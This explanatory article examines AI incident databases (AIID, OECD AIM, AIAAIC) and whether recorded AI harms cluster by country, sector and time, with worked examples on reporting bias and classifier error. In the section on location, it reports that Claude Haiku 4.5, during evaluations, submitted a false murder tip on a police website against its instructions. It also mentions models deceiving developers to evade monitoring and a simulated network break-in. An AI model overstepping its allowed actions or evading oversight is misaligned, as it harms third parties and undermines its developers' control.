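# Do AI side effects cluster by place, setting and period? What incident records can show

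## What is an AI side effect, and what does an incident record say about it?

An AI side effect is an unintended harmful effect of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in actual use. For example, a lawyer asks a drafting tool for precedents, the tool makes up a case, and the lawyer cites it in a brief filed with the court. A robotaxi stops in the road and blocks an ambulance. A chatbot encourages self-harm in someone who came to it for support. Public databases now hold records of thousands of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm. Most of these records include a date, and many include a country and a sector. Researchers can therefore study AI harm as epidemiologists study disease, by asking whether it occurs more often in some regions, kinds of use or periods, and if so, why.

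The term comes from medicine, where a drug can work in most patients and still injure a few. In the definition, "actual use" excludes failures in a laboratory or on a benchmark test, and "unintended" excludes deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice to get money out of a grandparent. The fraudster intends that harm, and a better voice model would make it worse.

### Side effects, incidents and hazards

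An incident is any event that a database lists as harm linked to an AI system, and the term covers much more than side effects. In *Editorial and Research Guide*, the handbook for editors of one such database, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask for an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. They tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database, for example, is not a side effect. It concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The same is true of the incident in an OECD record from November 2026, in which hackers hid malicious software in an update for German military drones.

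Some cases are hard to classify. If an attacker persuades a support chatbot to hand over someone's account, the harm is deliberate, although a weakness in the system made it possible. If an employer's screening tool rejects qualified women, the employer probably wanted only a shorter list of applicants, which makes the discrimination a side effect. The classification is less clear once the employer has learned of the problem and kept the tool. Atherton and McGregor offer misuse, failure and security as lenses on an event, and accept that more than one can apply.

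A hazard is an event that could have led to harm, or still could. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes hazards from incidents, whereas Atherton and McGregor count a near harm as an incident. If a robot swings wildly and a worker cuts the power before it causes harm, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, while Atherton and McGregor would class it as an incident.

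A system's deployment setting is the kind of place where it is used, its task and its users. The same language model can be used on a hospital ward or to prepare a court filing, with different stakes and different people checking its output. Incident metadata are the coded fields of a record: date, country, sector, system and type of harm.

### The three databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). One research assistant, Sam Yoon, collected most of its early incidents. Yoon started from a set of links that others had assembled, searched Google for key words from them and read the first three pages of results. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Anyone may now submit a report, and human editors decide whether it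 belongs to an existing incident, makes a new one or falls outside the scope. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 had come from 123 named contributors.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) fill in a date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The core fields include neither country nor sector. Those come from an optional add-on by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Two annotators classify each incident independently for the add-on, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of database fields, lists location, sector and probable level of intent among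 the add-on's codes. An analyst who wants to separate side effects from misuse in AIID, or to map them, must use the add-on or read the records and code them again.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) takes its events from the news, and open submission is still in development. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models label each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label the individual articles the same way, and the monitor keeps the most common label. Another model reads the top three articles on each event and fills in the country, industry, harm type, severity and affected parties. The OECD's page gives two figures for how many incidents or hazards this produces a day,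 around ten in one passage and thirty in another. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

Machine coding on this scale produces some odd records. One OECD record, dated 1 December 2026, covers both a break-in by OpenAI's GPT-6 models to a simulated company network in Britain and a real disruption of government services in Canada. But its country field lists only the United Kingdom.

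The AIAAIC Repository takes its name from "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. It began as a private project on reputational risk and is independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Members of the public can submit cases through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against a user guide. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, report that the repository holds more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving both use and misuse, drawn from media, research and legal reports. Its scope is wide enough to include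 Adobe's training of an image model on competitors' pictures, though Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, doubt that this meets every definition of an incident. They also found that AIAAIC has fields for country and sector, which AIID lacks, but no equivalent of AIID's field for the harmed parties.

| Database | Who runs it | How events get in | Date | Country | Sector |
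|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Public submissions, human editors | Yes | Optional add-on only | Optional add-on only |
| AIM | OECD | Daily news feed, language models | Yes | Yes, machine-coded | Yes, machine-coded |
| AIAAIC | Independent initiative founded by Charlie Pownall | Public submissions, human reviewers | Year | Yes | Yes |

Pooling the three sources produces an unbalanced sample. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries, of which 7,027 (72%) came from AIM. Any pattern by country or month in such a pool mostly reflects machine-sorted news, and the same event may appear two or three times.

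### Who, where and when

Epidemiologists begin describing an outbreak by asking who fell ill, where, and when. For AI harm, "who" has to include the system as well as the people it hurt. A product's name doesn't reliably identify the system behind it because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a system named in 2022 may differ technically from one with the same name in 2026. "Where" means both the deployment setting and the country. For "when", AIID's editors prefer the date of the harmful event. If they can't establish it, they use the date of a lawsuit or first public report, or, as a last resort, an article's publication date. A chart of AIID records by month therefore mixes dates of harm with dates of lawsuits, reports and articles.

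How cases were found matters at least as much as how they were coded. In passive surveillance, a health department waits for doctors and laboratories to report cases. In active surveillance, its staff look for cases in a defined population, for instance by phoning every clinic in a district each week or testing every pupil in a school. Active surveillance costs more, but the investigators know how many people they examined, so they can calculate a rate and take a finding of no cases seriously.

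All three AI databases are passive in this sense. Mengesha and colleagues report that most AIID contributors send in articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or search for coverage in other languages. AIM's software searches the news every day, but it cannot find a harm that no journalist wrote about. An active counterpart would be an audit in which people read 10,000 randomly chosen chatbot conversations from each of two countries.

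Aviation incident reports have long had the same limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites the voluntary reporting system that NASA runs for flight crews and other aviation staff. NASA states that these reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend.

### From harm to record

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw incident count mixes at least three quantities. Written as an identity, the relation is:

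**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, measured in miles, conversations, decisions or another unit that suits the system. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event is recorded. Multiplying the three gives the average number of recorded events to expect, and small counts will vary around that average by chance.

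An invented example shows how misleading a count can be. Its figures cover one kind of AI system in two countries over one year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 50 million |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 20% | 2% |
| Records | 20 | 4 |
| Records per million uses | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Country A has five times as many records as Country B, but B has twice as many harmful events on half as much use, so its harm rate is four times as high. As the last row shows, an analyst who knew the exposure in both countries and divided by it would still rank A as 2.5 times worse than B. To get the order right, the analyst would also need to know that a harmful event is more than 2.5 times as likely to be reported in A as in B. In this example, it is ten times as likely.

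Small differences can build up to a tenfold gap in reporting. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 76% of events pass each stage in Country A and 52% in Country B. After six stages, about 19% of events in Country A and 2% in Country B would enter the database.

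Real reporting probably varies this way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence seldom produce a single event to report.

Comparing one place with itself over time avoids part of the difficulty, because a constant bias cancels out, but the bias may change. In aviation, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on reporting in AIID. Public attention brings in more reports as use grows, but growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The paper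 suggests that under-reporting probably dominates, but does not measure it.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. In about 2.4 million and 4 million of these, respectively, the chatbot did harm by encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. The share of harmful conversations therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same two years, the matching AIID records about individual people rose from two to six. Records and conversations both tripled, so the number of records per conversation stayed the same and didn't reflect the improvement. If the estimates are right, this happened because a harmful conversation became about 1.8 times as likely to leave a record. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot,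 and the record counts are very small.

The identity fits side effects better than misuse. A side effect can occur whenever someone uses the system, so the amount of use is a sensible measure of the opportunity for side effects. The number of frauds, however, depends on how many fraudsters there are and whom they choose to target. Attackers also don't declare their attempts, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either.

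### Why a pattern might point to distribution shift

Developers build and test a system on particular cases, such as certain roads, certain patients, or text in certain languages. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones it is used on. The mix of inputs may be different, or the same input may have a different right answer. An error rate measured in testing may therefore not hold in use.

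Places and seasons differ in ways that could affect AI side effects, such as weather, accents, hospital equipment and local law. Turri and Dzombak remark that AI failures have tended to be specific to a context and a system, whereas in older fields such as aviation the same faulty part often causes many events. For example, if developers tested a driving system on dry streets and its cameras lose the lane markings under snow, it would crash more often per mile in a northern city than in a southern one, and the gap would open in January and close by July. Heavier press coverage in the north could also produce a gap between the cities, but it would less easily explain the seasonal change unless that coverage also fell every summer.

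## What counts as one case, and where did it happen?

Suppose police in the snowy northern city log every scraped bumper, while police in the southern city log only crashes that injure someone. The northern city will have more recorded crashes even if the driving system performs equally well in both. Epidemiologists guard against this with a case definition, a written rule for which events count. It specifies what must have happened, to whom, where and when, and for AI it must also specify which systems qualify. Investigators apply the same rule everywhere, and if they change it, they recode the old cases or start a new series.

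Because evidence arrives gradually, they also grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed. After a wedding that left guests ill, a suspected case might be any guest who had diarrhoea within three days. A sick guest who ate the chicken would be a probable case, and a guest whose stool sample grew *Salmonella* would be a confirmed case. Grading lets them start counting early and later check whether a pattern holds among the confirmed cases alone.

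### A sample definition

For the made-up court citation, an invented definition could look like this.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | A document filed with a court cites a decision that does not exist, and an AI text generator produced the citation |
| Person and system | Any lawyer or self-represented party; any text generator, with its version if known |
| Place | The country of the court |
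| Time | The date of filing, within 2026 |
| Suspected | The court or the other side cannot find the decision |
| Probable | The decision does not exist, and the filer used a text generator for the document |
| Confirmed | The filer admits, or the system's logs show, that the generator produced the citation |
| Not a case | The filer removes the citation before filing, or a person invented it deliberately |

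Under this rule, a brief that cites nine invented court decisions is one case, because the unit is the filing. An analyst interested in the tool's error rate might prefer to count citations.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for such rules, called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). It produces questions such as "Among filings to US federal courts that lawyers prepared with a text generator, how many cite a non-existent decision per year?" The template has no separate slot for place, so anyone comparing countries has to include it in the subject or the opportunity. If a search finds many events that meet some of the conditions but few that meet all of them, the definition may be too narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues advise loosening the question.

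AI incidents often can't be given the confirmed grade. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that to investigate an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other software or the web, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools it used. Public databases seldom hold any of these. Even the developer may not have them, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, since logs can be incomplete or lost. Some of the AI Incident Database's optional coding schemes do let annotators record uncertainty. In the CSET scheme, they can answer "maybe" when asked whether an incident involved AI at all, and another scheme separates "known" from "potential" technical causes. These are the nearest equivalents to medical grades, but they cover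 only part of the database.

### How the databases define an incident

The OECD counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

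AIID's rule also covers near harms, but only if something outside the system prevented the injury, so a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify. Atherton and McGregor have editors decide whether AI played a large enough part in an event by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They exclude ordinary inconveniences, such as a chatbot outage that only annoyed its users.

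*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition, which covers a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. The words "public" and "sudden" matter a great deal for comparisons between places. Because an event must become public to count as a case, a country with few reporters will have fewer cases by definition, as well as fewer reports of them. "Sudden" fits a crash much better than a benefits algorithm that underpays people for years.

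The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how far such wording can change a pattern. They give each sector's count of the incidents that CSET's annotators have coded, before and after applying CSET's test, which is stricter than AIID's. The test requires an identifiable entity that experienced harm, or a risk of it, with a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system.

| Sector | All coded AIID incidents | Those meeting CSET's definition |
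|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |

The three sectors have similar numbers of cases under AIID's rule. When the same events are counted under CSET's rule, law enforcement has at least twice as many cases as either of the others. The numbers are small, but a ranking that depends this much on the wording of the rule is weak evidence about where AI does most harm.

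The AI Incident Database (AIID) has also changed its criteria over time. It describes them as "adaptive", and its editors' guide contains a growing set of rules. This suits a new technology, but it means the database might accept an event it rejected a few years earlier.

### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties to report harms could give a steadier count than news coverage does, because a company would have to report a harm whether or not a journalist noticed it, but so far these duties are narrow.

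Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires reporting of any "serious incident": a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. According to Mengesha and colleagues, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office.

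The Act takes effect in stages. It originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Anyone counting European reports would need to check when the reporting duty began for each kind of system, because a new duty can cause a sudden rise in the count.

California's SB 53 already applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things: unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers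 have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition but starts in 2027, so it adds no reports in December 2026. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

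A lawyer's invented citation would fall under neither American law. These laws also give outside researchers little help with the harms they do cover. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in California or New York to disclose the reports publicly, and no mandate in the EU to pool or publish them. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting. In October, the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) announced a White House mandate for AI companies to report security incidents, a category that would exclude most side effects. Researchers still depend on news-based records to map harm across countries.

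### How AIM turns news into cases

AIM is the largest of these sources, and language models apply its case definition. Each day they sort about 1,000 news events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition. According to the OECD, GPT-4o mini first filters out events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest. The same two models then check the individual articles, and this check can change the first label. If two of an incident's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.

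Next, software looks for duplicates by finding the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one. Another model, o3-mini, then checks whether any of them describes the same incident. If none does, AIM creates a new record. The same model fills in the country and other fields from the top three articles, each from a different outlet. AIM ranks articles by their outlet's standing in its own country.

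A model therefore infers the country from three news stories. If all three were written in London about a harm in Lagos, the country recorded depends on how clearly they separate the two. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after an accident could then add a second record, perhaps in another country, unless the similarity check catches it.

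This process dates from November 2024. Before that, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, AIM used a classifier that checked whether single sentences linked two names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, to an AI incident. The definition of an incident was also different, covering an "unexpected or unintended event" that led to harm, potential harm or merely a deviation from expected performance. It was wider than today's definition in that it included poor performance without harm, but it was closer to the idea of a side effect, since today's definition doesn't require the event to be unintended. A change in the share of misuse around late 2024 could come from the new definition alone.

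The OECD says it is recoding the older records with the new method, but doesn't say how many it has finished. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 may combine two case definitions, with an unknown mixture of both in the earlier data. The US rule for reporting driverless-car crashes has also changed. When the codes for causes of death are revised, statisticians code one sample of deaths under both systems and measure the difference. An analyst could do the same for AIM by running a few thousand older events through both methods, separately for each country.

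### How classification errors make false patterns

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it accepts, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it rejects. When true cases are rare, even a classifier with high specificity can accept more false cases than true ones.

If 10 of 1,000 AI-related news events are true cases, a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% accepts, on average, 9.5 true cases and 19.8 false ones (2% of the other 990). About two thirds of the resulting records are wrong, despite the high sensitivity and specificity.

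The old AIM classifier shows that this is a practical worry. The OECD reports a precision of 89% (the share of accepted items that were true) and a sensitivity of 90%. But the test set contained 245 incidents and only 94 non-incidents. If the figures refer to the incident class, the classifier wrongly accepted about 27 of those 94, a specificity of roughly 71%. The OECD had chosen non-incidents that resembled incidents, so the classifier would have wrongly accepted ordinary news less often. Still, we shouldn't expect 89% precision in a stream where only one event in a hundred is an incident. The model that sorted incidents by type of harm had a lower precision, 57%.

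Errors like these can create or hide a difference between countries. The table uses invented numbers. The first two rows use the classifier described above, and the last row assumes it makes no false acceptances.

| Situation | True cases, A and B | Records, A and B | True ratio, B to A | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 1,000 AI news events and B has 3,000 | 10 and 10 | 29.3 and 69.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
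| Both have 1,000 events, but B has more harm | 10 and 20 | 29.3 and 38.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Sensitivity is 60% in A's language and 90% in B's | 100 and 100 | 60 and 90 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the first row, country B looks worse only because its press writes more about AI, which gives the classifier more articles to misclassify. In the second, false positives in both countries make a twofold difference look like a difference of only a third. The last row is the most troubling for a worldwide monitor because language models tend to work better in some languages than in others.

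An analyst who knows the error rates can undo much of this:

**true cases = (records − (1 − specificity) × events) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For Country A in the first row, that is (29.3 − 20) ÷ 0.93, or 10. The error rates for each language are hard to estimate. Reviewers can find false positives by checking a sample of accepted records, but missed cases are among the rejected records. Here only about one reject in 1,940 is a missed case, so reviewers would have to read thousands of articles to find a handful. When cases are rare, the formula is also sensitive to small errors in these rates. If the true specificity were 97%, the same 29.3 records would imply no true cases.

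Human coders can also classify cases inconsistently. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. If one person codes the French cases and another the Brazilian ones, some of the apparent difference between the countries may come from the coders. Having each person code cases from both countries would help. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's reports, which avoids differences between human coders, but the classifier then needs to be tested in each language.

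### Where did it happen?

Even a perfectly classified case can have several places. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site for tips about open homicide cases, indicating that it might have information about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, according to an AFP report quoted by Slashdot. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

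The party that received the false tip was in Philadelphia. Anthropic, in San Francisco, was both the developer and the deployer, since this happened in the company's own evaluations or internal use. The server could have been in a third place. If the server was also in the United States, the case appears in the same country whichever location is recorded. But on a map of US states, it appears in Pennsylvania if the recipient's location is recorded and in California if Anthropic's is. If the random selection had picked a police site in Toronto, the same choice would have determined whether the case appeared in Canada or the United States.

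Which location to use depends on the question. To find out who bears the harm, an analyst should use the victim's location. The developer's location is useful for deciding which regulator could act, but it would concentrate cases in the few places where large AI companies have their headquarters. For distribution shift, the relevant location is where the system received its inputs, which for a chatbot is usually the user's country and in this case is the website. A server's location will rarely explain a wrong answer. A good record would keep these locations in separate fields. Any measure of use would have to be sorted by the same type of location as the cases, since it makes no sense to divide cases counted by the victim's country by use counted by the developer's.

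The Philadelphia record also depends on a police statement for its location. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A coder working from that report alone could not have placed the case in a city.

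Searching AIID's descriptions for country names can also mislead, because Atherton and McGregor advise editors to name the state when a local American place needs explaining and the country when a foreign one does. Such a search may find the Canadian case and miss the one in Pennsylvania.

It is debatable whether this event counts as a case. AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, but this one reached a public agency. If the spam marking kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, it was an outside safeguard, and the event fits AIID's idea of a near harm. Under the OECD's rule, it would more naturally be a hazard. Anthropic judged that the cases it reported had minimal real-world impact. The evidence for the event is strong because the developer's account matches the police site's records. Under AIID's rules, the event clearly dates to July, when the model sent the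 form, not October, when the news came out.

### How many cases was it?

AIID separates reports from incidents. A news story, a lawsuit and a regulator's notice about one crash are three reports of one incident, so a much-discussed event doesn't inflate the count. A separate event is harder to count when the same system fails again in the same way.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. The 2026 guide requires only "substantially similar" causes. It also lets editors create a full incident instead if treating the event as a variant would hide a distinct actor, location or institutional response. This is sensible for readers looking for a particular event, but it makes places harder to compare. For example, a face-recognition gate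 might wrongly stop 40 travellers at one airport, and an editor might write one record. If the same gate wrongly stops one traveller at each of four airports in another country, an editor who wants to preserve the locations might write four records, giving that country four times the records for a tenth of the harm.

An event within a coordinated operation can be counted twice. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the operation and another for the event, if both are useful and well documented. They ask editors to link the two records, but analysts have to check for these links to remove the overlap.

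The hardest cases are harms spread over many people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. AIID lists the scandal as Incident 101. Paeth and colleagues ask whether it should be one incident or one for each family, and point out that its beginning and end are both unclear. As a single record, it counts the same on a map of Europe as one bad translation.

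Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem in their study of chatbots and self-harm. The rise in AIID records from two in 2024 to six in 2025 counts only records about individual people. For 2025, their search also found three safety tests and three composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A language model judged that the twelve records together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Depending on the unit, the increase was threefold, sixfold or more than five-thousandfold. To address this, they attached a range of harms to every record and added up the ranges. An analyst comparing places could publish both the number of records and the total range of harms, and be suspicious of a difference that appears in only one of them.

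## Why do most recorded incidents come from a few countries?

Most recorded AI incidents come from a handful of countries, whichever unit an analyst counts. Agarwal and Nene found that the United States, the United Kingdom and China accounted for about 60% of the 905 incidents AIAAIC held in May 2024. The table shows their counts for five countries alongside approximate populations.

| Country | Incidents | Share of all 905 | Population (millions) | Incidents per 10 million people |
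|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 340 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 69 | 8.6 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 1,410 | 0.38 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 1,450 | 0.14 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 41 | 4.4 |

Canada has about 30 times as many recorded incidents per person as India. The American lead may come partly from how incidents are coded, since AIAAIC's country field can refer to where an incident originated or to where it mainly took effect. A harm in Nigeria from a chatbot built in California could appear under the United States.

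African countries supply very few records. Between February 2020 and July 2026, their share averaged about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in AIID, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, roughly 18% of the world's population. Per person, AIM therefore has about 17 times as many incidents from the rest of the world as from Africa, and AIID has about five times as many.

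Most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Many of these are misuse, so Africa's share of recorded side effects may be even smaller than its share of recorded incidents. Misuse also makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* assembled from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Suppose that it made up 70% of AIID's African records, an invented figure, and 43% of the others. Africa would then supply about 2.3% of AIID's remaining incidents, compared with 4.2% of all its incidents.

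Iradukunda suggests that deepfakes and scams dominate the records because they are easier to discover. A deepfake circulates in public, and the victim of a scam usually notices the missing money. Diffuse harms and harms inside institutions are discovered only if someone looks for them, and few people in Africa are employed to monitor AI harm.

### Rival explanations

A country could have many recorded incidents because of heavy AI use, a high rate of harm or thorough reporting. The explanations in the table lead to different predictions that could be tested.

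| Explanation | What it predicts | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI more | Records per unit of use are similar everywhere | Divide records by a measure of use |
| Each use does more harm | The gap remains when investigators look equally hard everywhere | Audit random samples of uses in each country |
| More journalists cover AI | The gap is wide for minor harms and narrower for deaths, which even a small press tends to report | Compare countries separately on fatal and minor incidents |
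| Collectors search mainly in English | In a multilingual country, harms reported in English are over-represented | Repeat the search in local languages and count the new cases |
| Court files are open to the public | The gap is widest for harms that lead to lawsuits | Leave out incidents known only from court papers |
| The law requires reports | Records jump when the duty starts, and only for the systems it covers | Compare covered and uncovered systems before and after that date |

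Several of these explanations could be true at once, and their effects would multiply. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and 47% of AIAAIC's incidents. If use alone explained the gap, Americans would have to use AI about 20 times as much per person as everyone else. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a figure that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, which would make Americans about five times as likely as other people to use it. Other causes would then have to explain the remaining fourfold gap. But ChatGPT is only one product, and the two figures come from different years, so this rough calculation shows only that use probably explains part of the gap.

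Compulsory reporting can't explain much of this concentration. American regulators require reports of some driverless-car crashes, but only 86 of AIAAIC's 905 incidents were in the automotive sector. Even if all 86 were American, removing them would lower the US share only from 47% to 41%.

Africa's share of recorded incidents is more than three times as high in AIID as in AIM. Both databases cover the same months, so neither the amount of AI use in Africa nor the harm it does can explain the gap. The difference must come from how the databases find, define, locate and count incidents. AIID scans African news sources and fact-checking services, which probably contributes to its higher share.

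Repeated coverage may widen the gap between countries in AIM. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 85 records for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, four individual cases remained. An American case that the press covers for months can produce many more records than a Kenyan case that a paper covers once.

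The reading habits of a few people also have a large effect on which countries appear in the records. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in AIID by May 2024, and the busiest contributor had submitted 149. The outlets that supplied the most reports were the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC, all of which publish in English. Africa's 4.2% share of a database of about 1,460 incidents is only about 60 incidents, so a contributor in Nairobi who added 149 African incidents could more than triple the continent's total without any change in how much harm AI does there.

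### What the press of each country covers

News coverage could affect which kinds of harm are recorded, as well as how many. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language outlets in six countries. The researchers used GDELT, a service that indexes online news worldwide, to find articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that described negative effects and to sort those effects into seven categories. On a sample, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the researchers' own, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.90 out of a possible 1.

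The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned three of the categories. An article could count in more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
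| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The countries differed by more than chance would readily explain in six of the seven categories, including these three, but not in privacy and security.

South African outlets mentioned malicious use about as often as American ones did. If the rest of the African press is similar, a special interest in deepfakes and fraud doesn't explain why those topics dominate the African incident records. But South Africa is only one country, and many of the articles discuss possible future harms, which would not qualify as incidents.

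The heavy South African coverage of socioeconomic harm might even reduce the number of records. This category includes growing inequality and worse jobs, which are slow harms that incident databases tend to miss. If reporters in two countries published the same number of articles about AI harm, the country with more articles about car crashes would probably have more recorded incidents.

The choice of outlets may explain some of these differences. Within the United States, 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, compared with 40.2% from centre-right outlets. That gap of 14.5 percentage points is about three-quarters of the 19.5-point gap between South Africa and Israel. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles on their filtered list, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so each country's figures describe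 its freely available English-language news. They also drew their search terms from the New York Times and from articles in AIID, so they may have missed stories that describe AI in other words.

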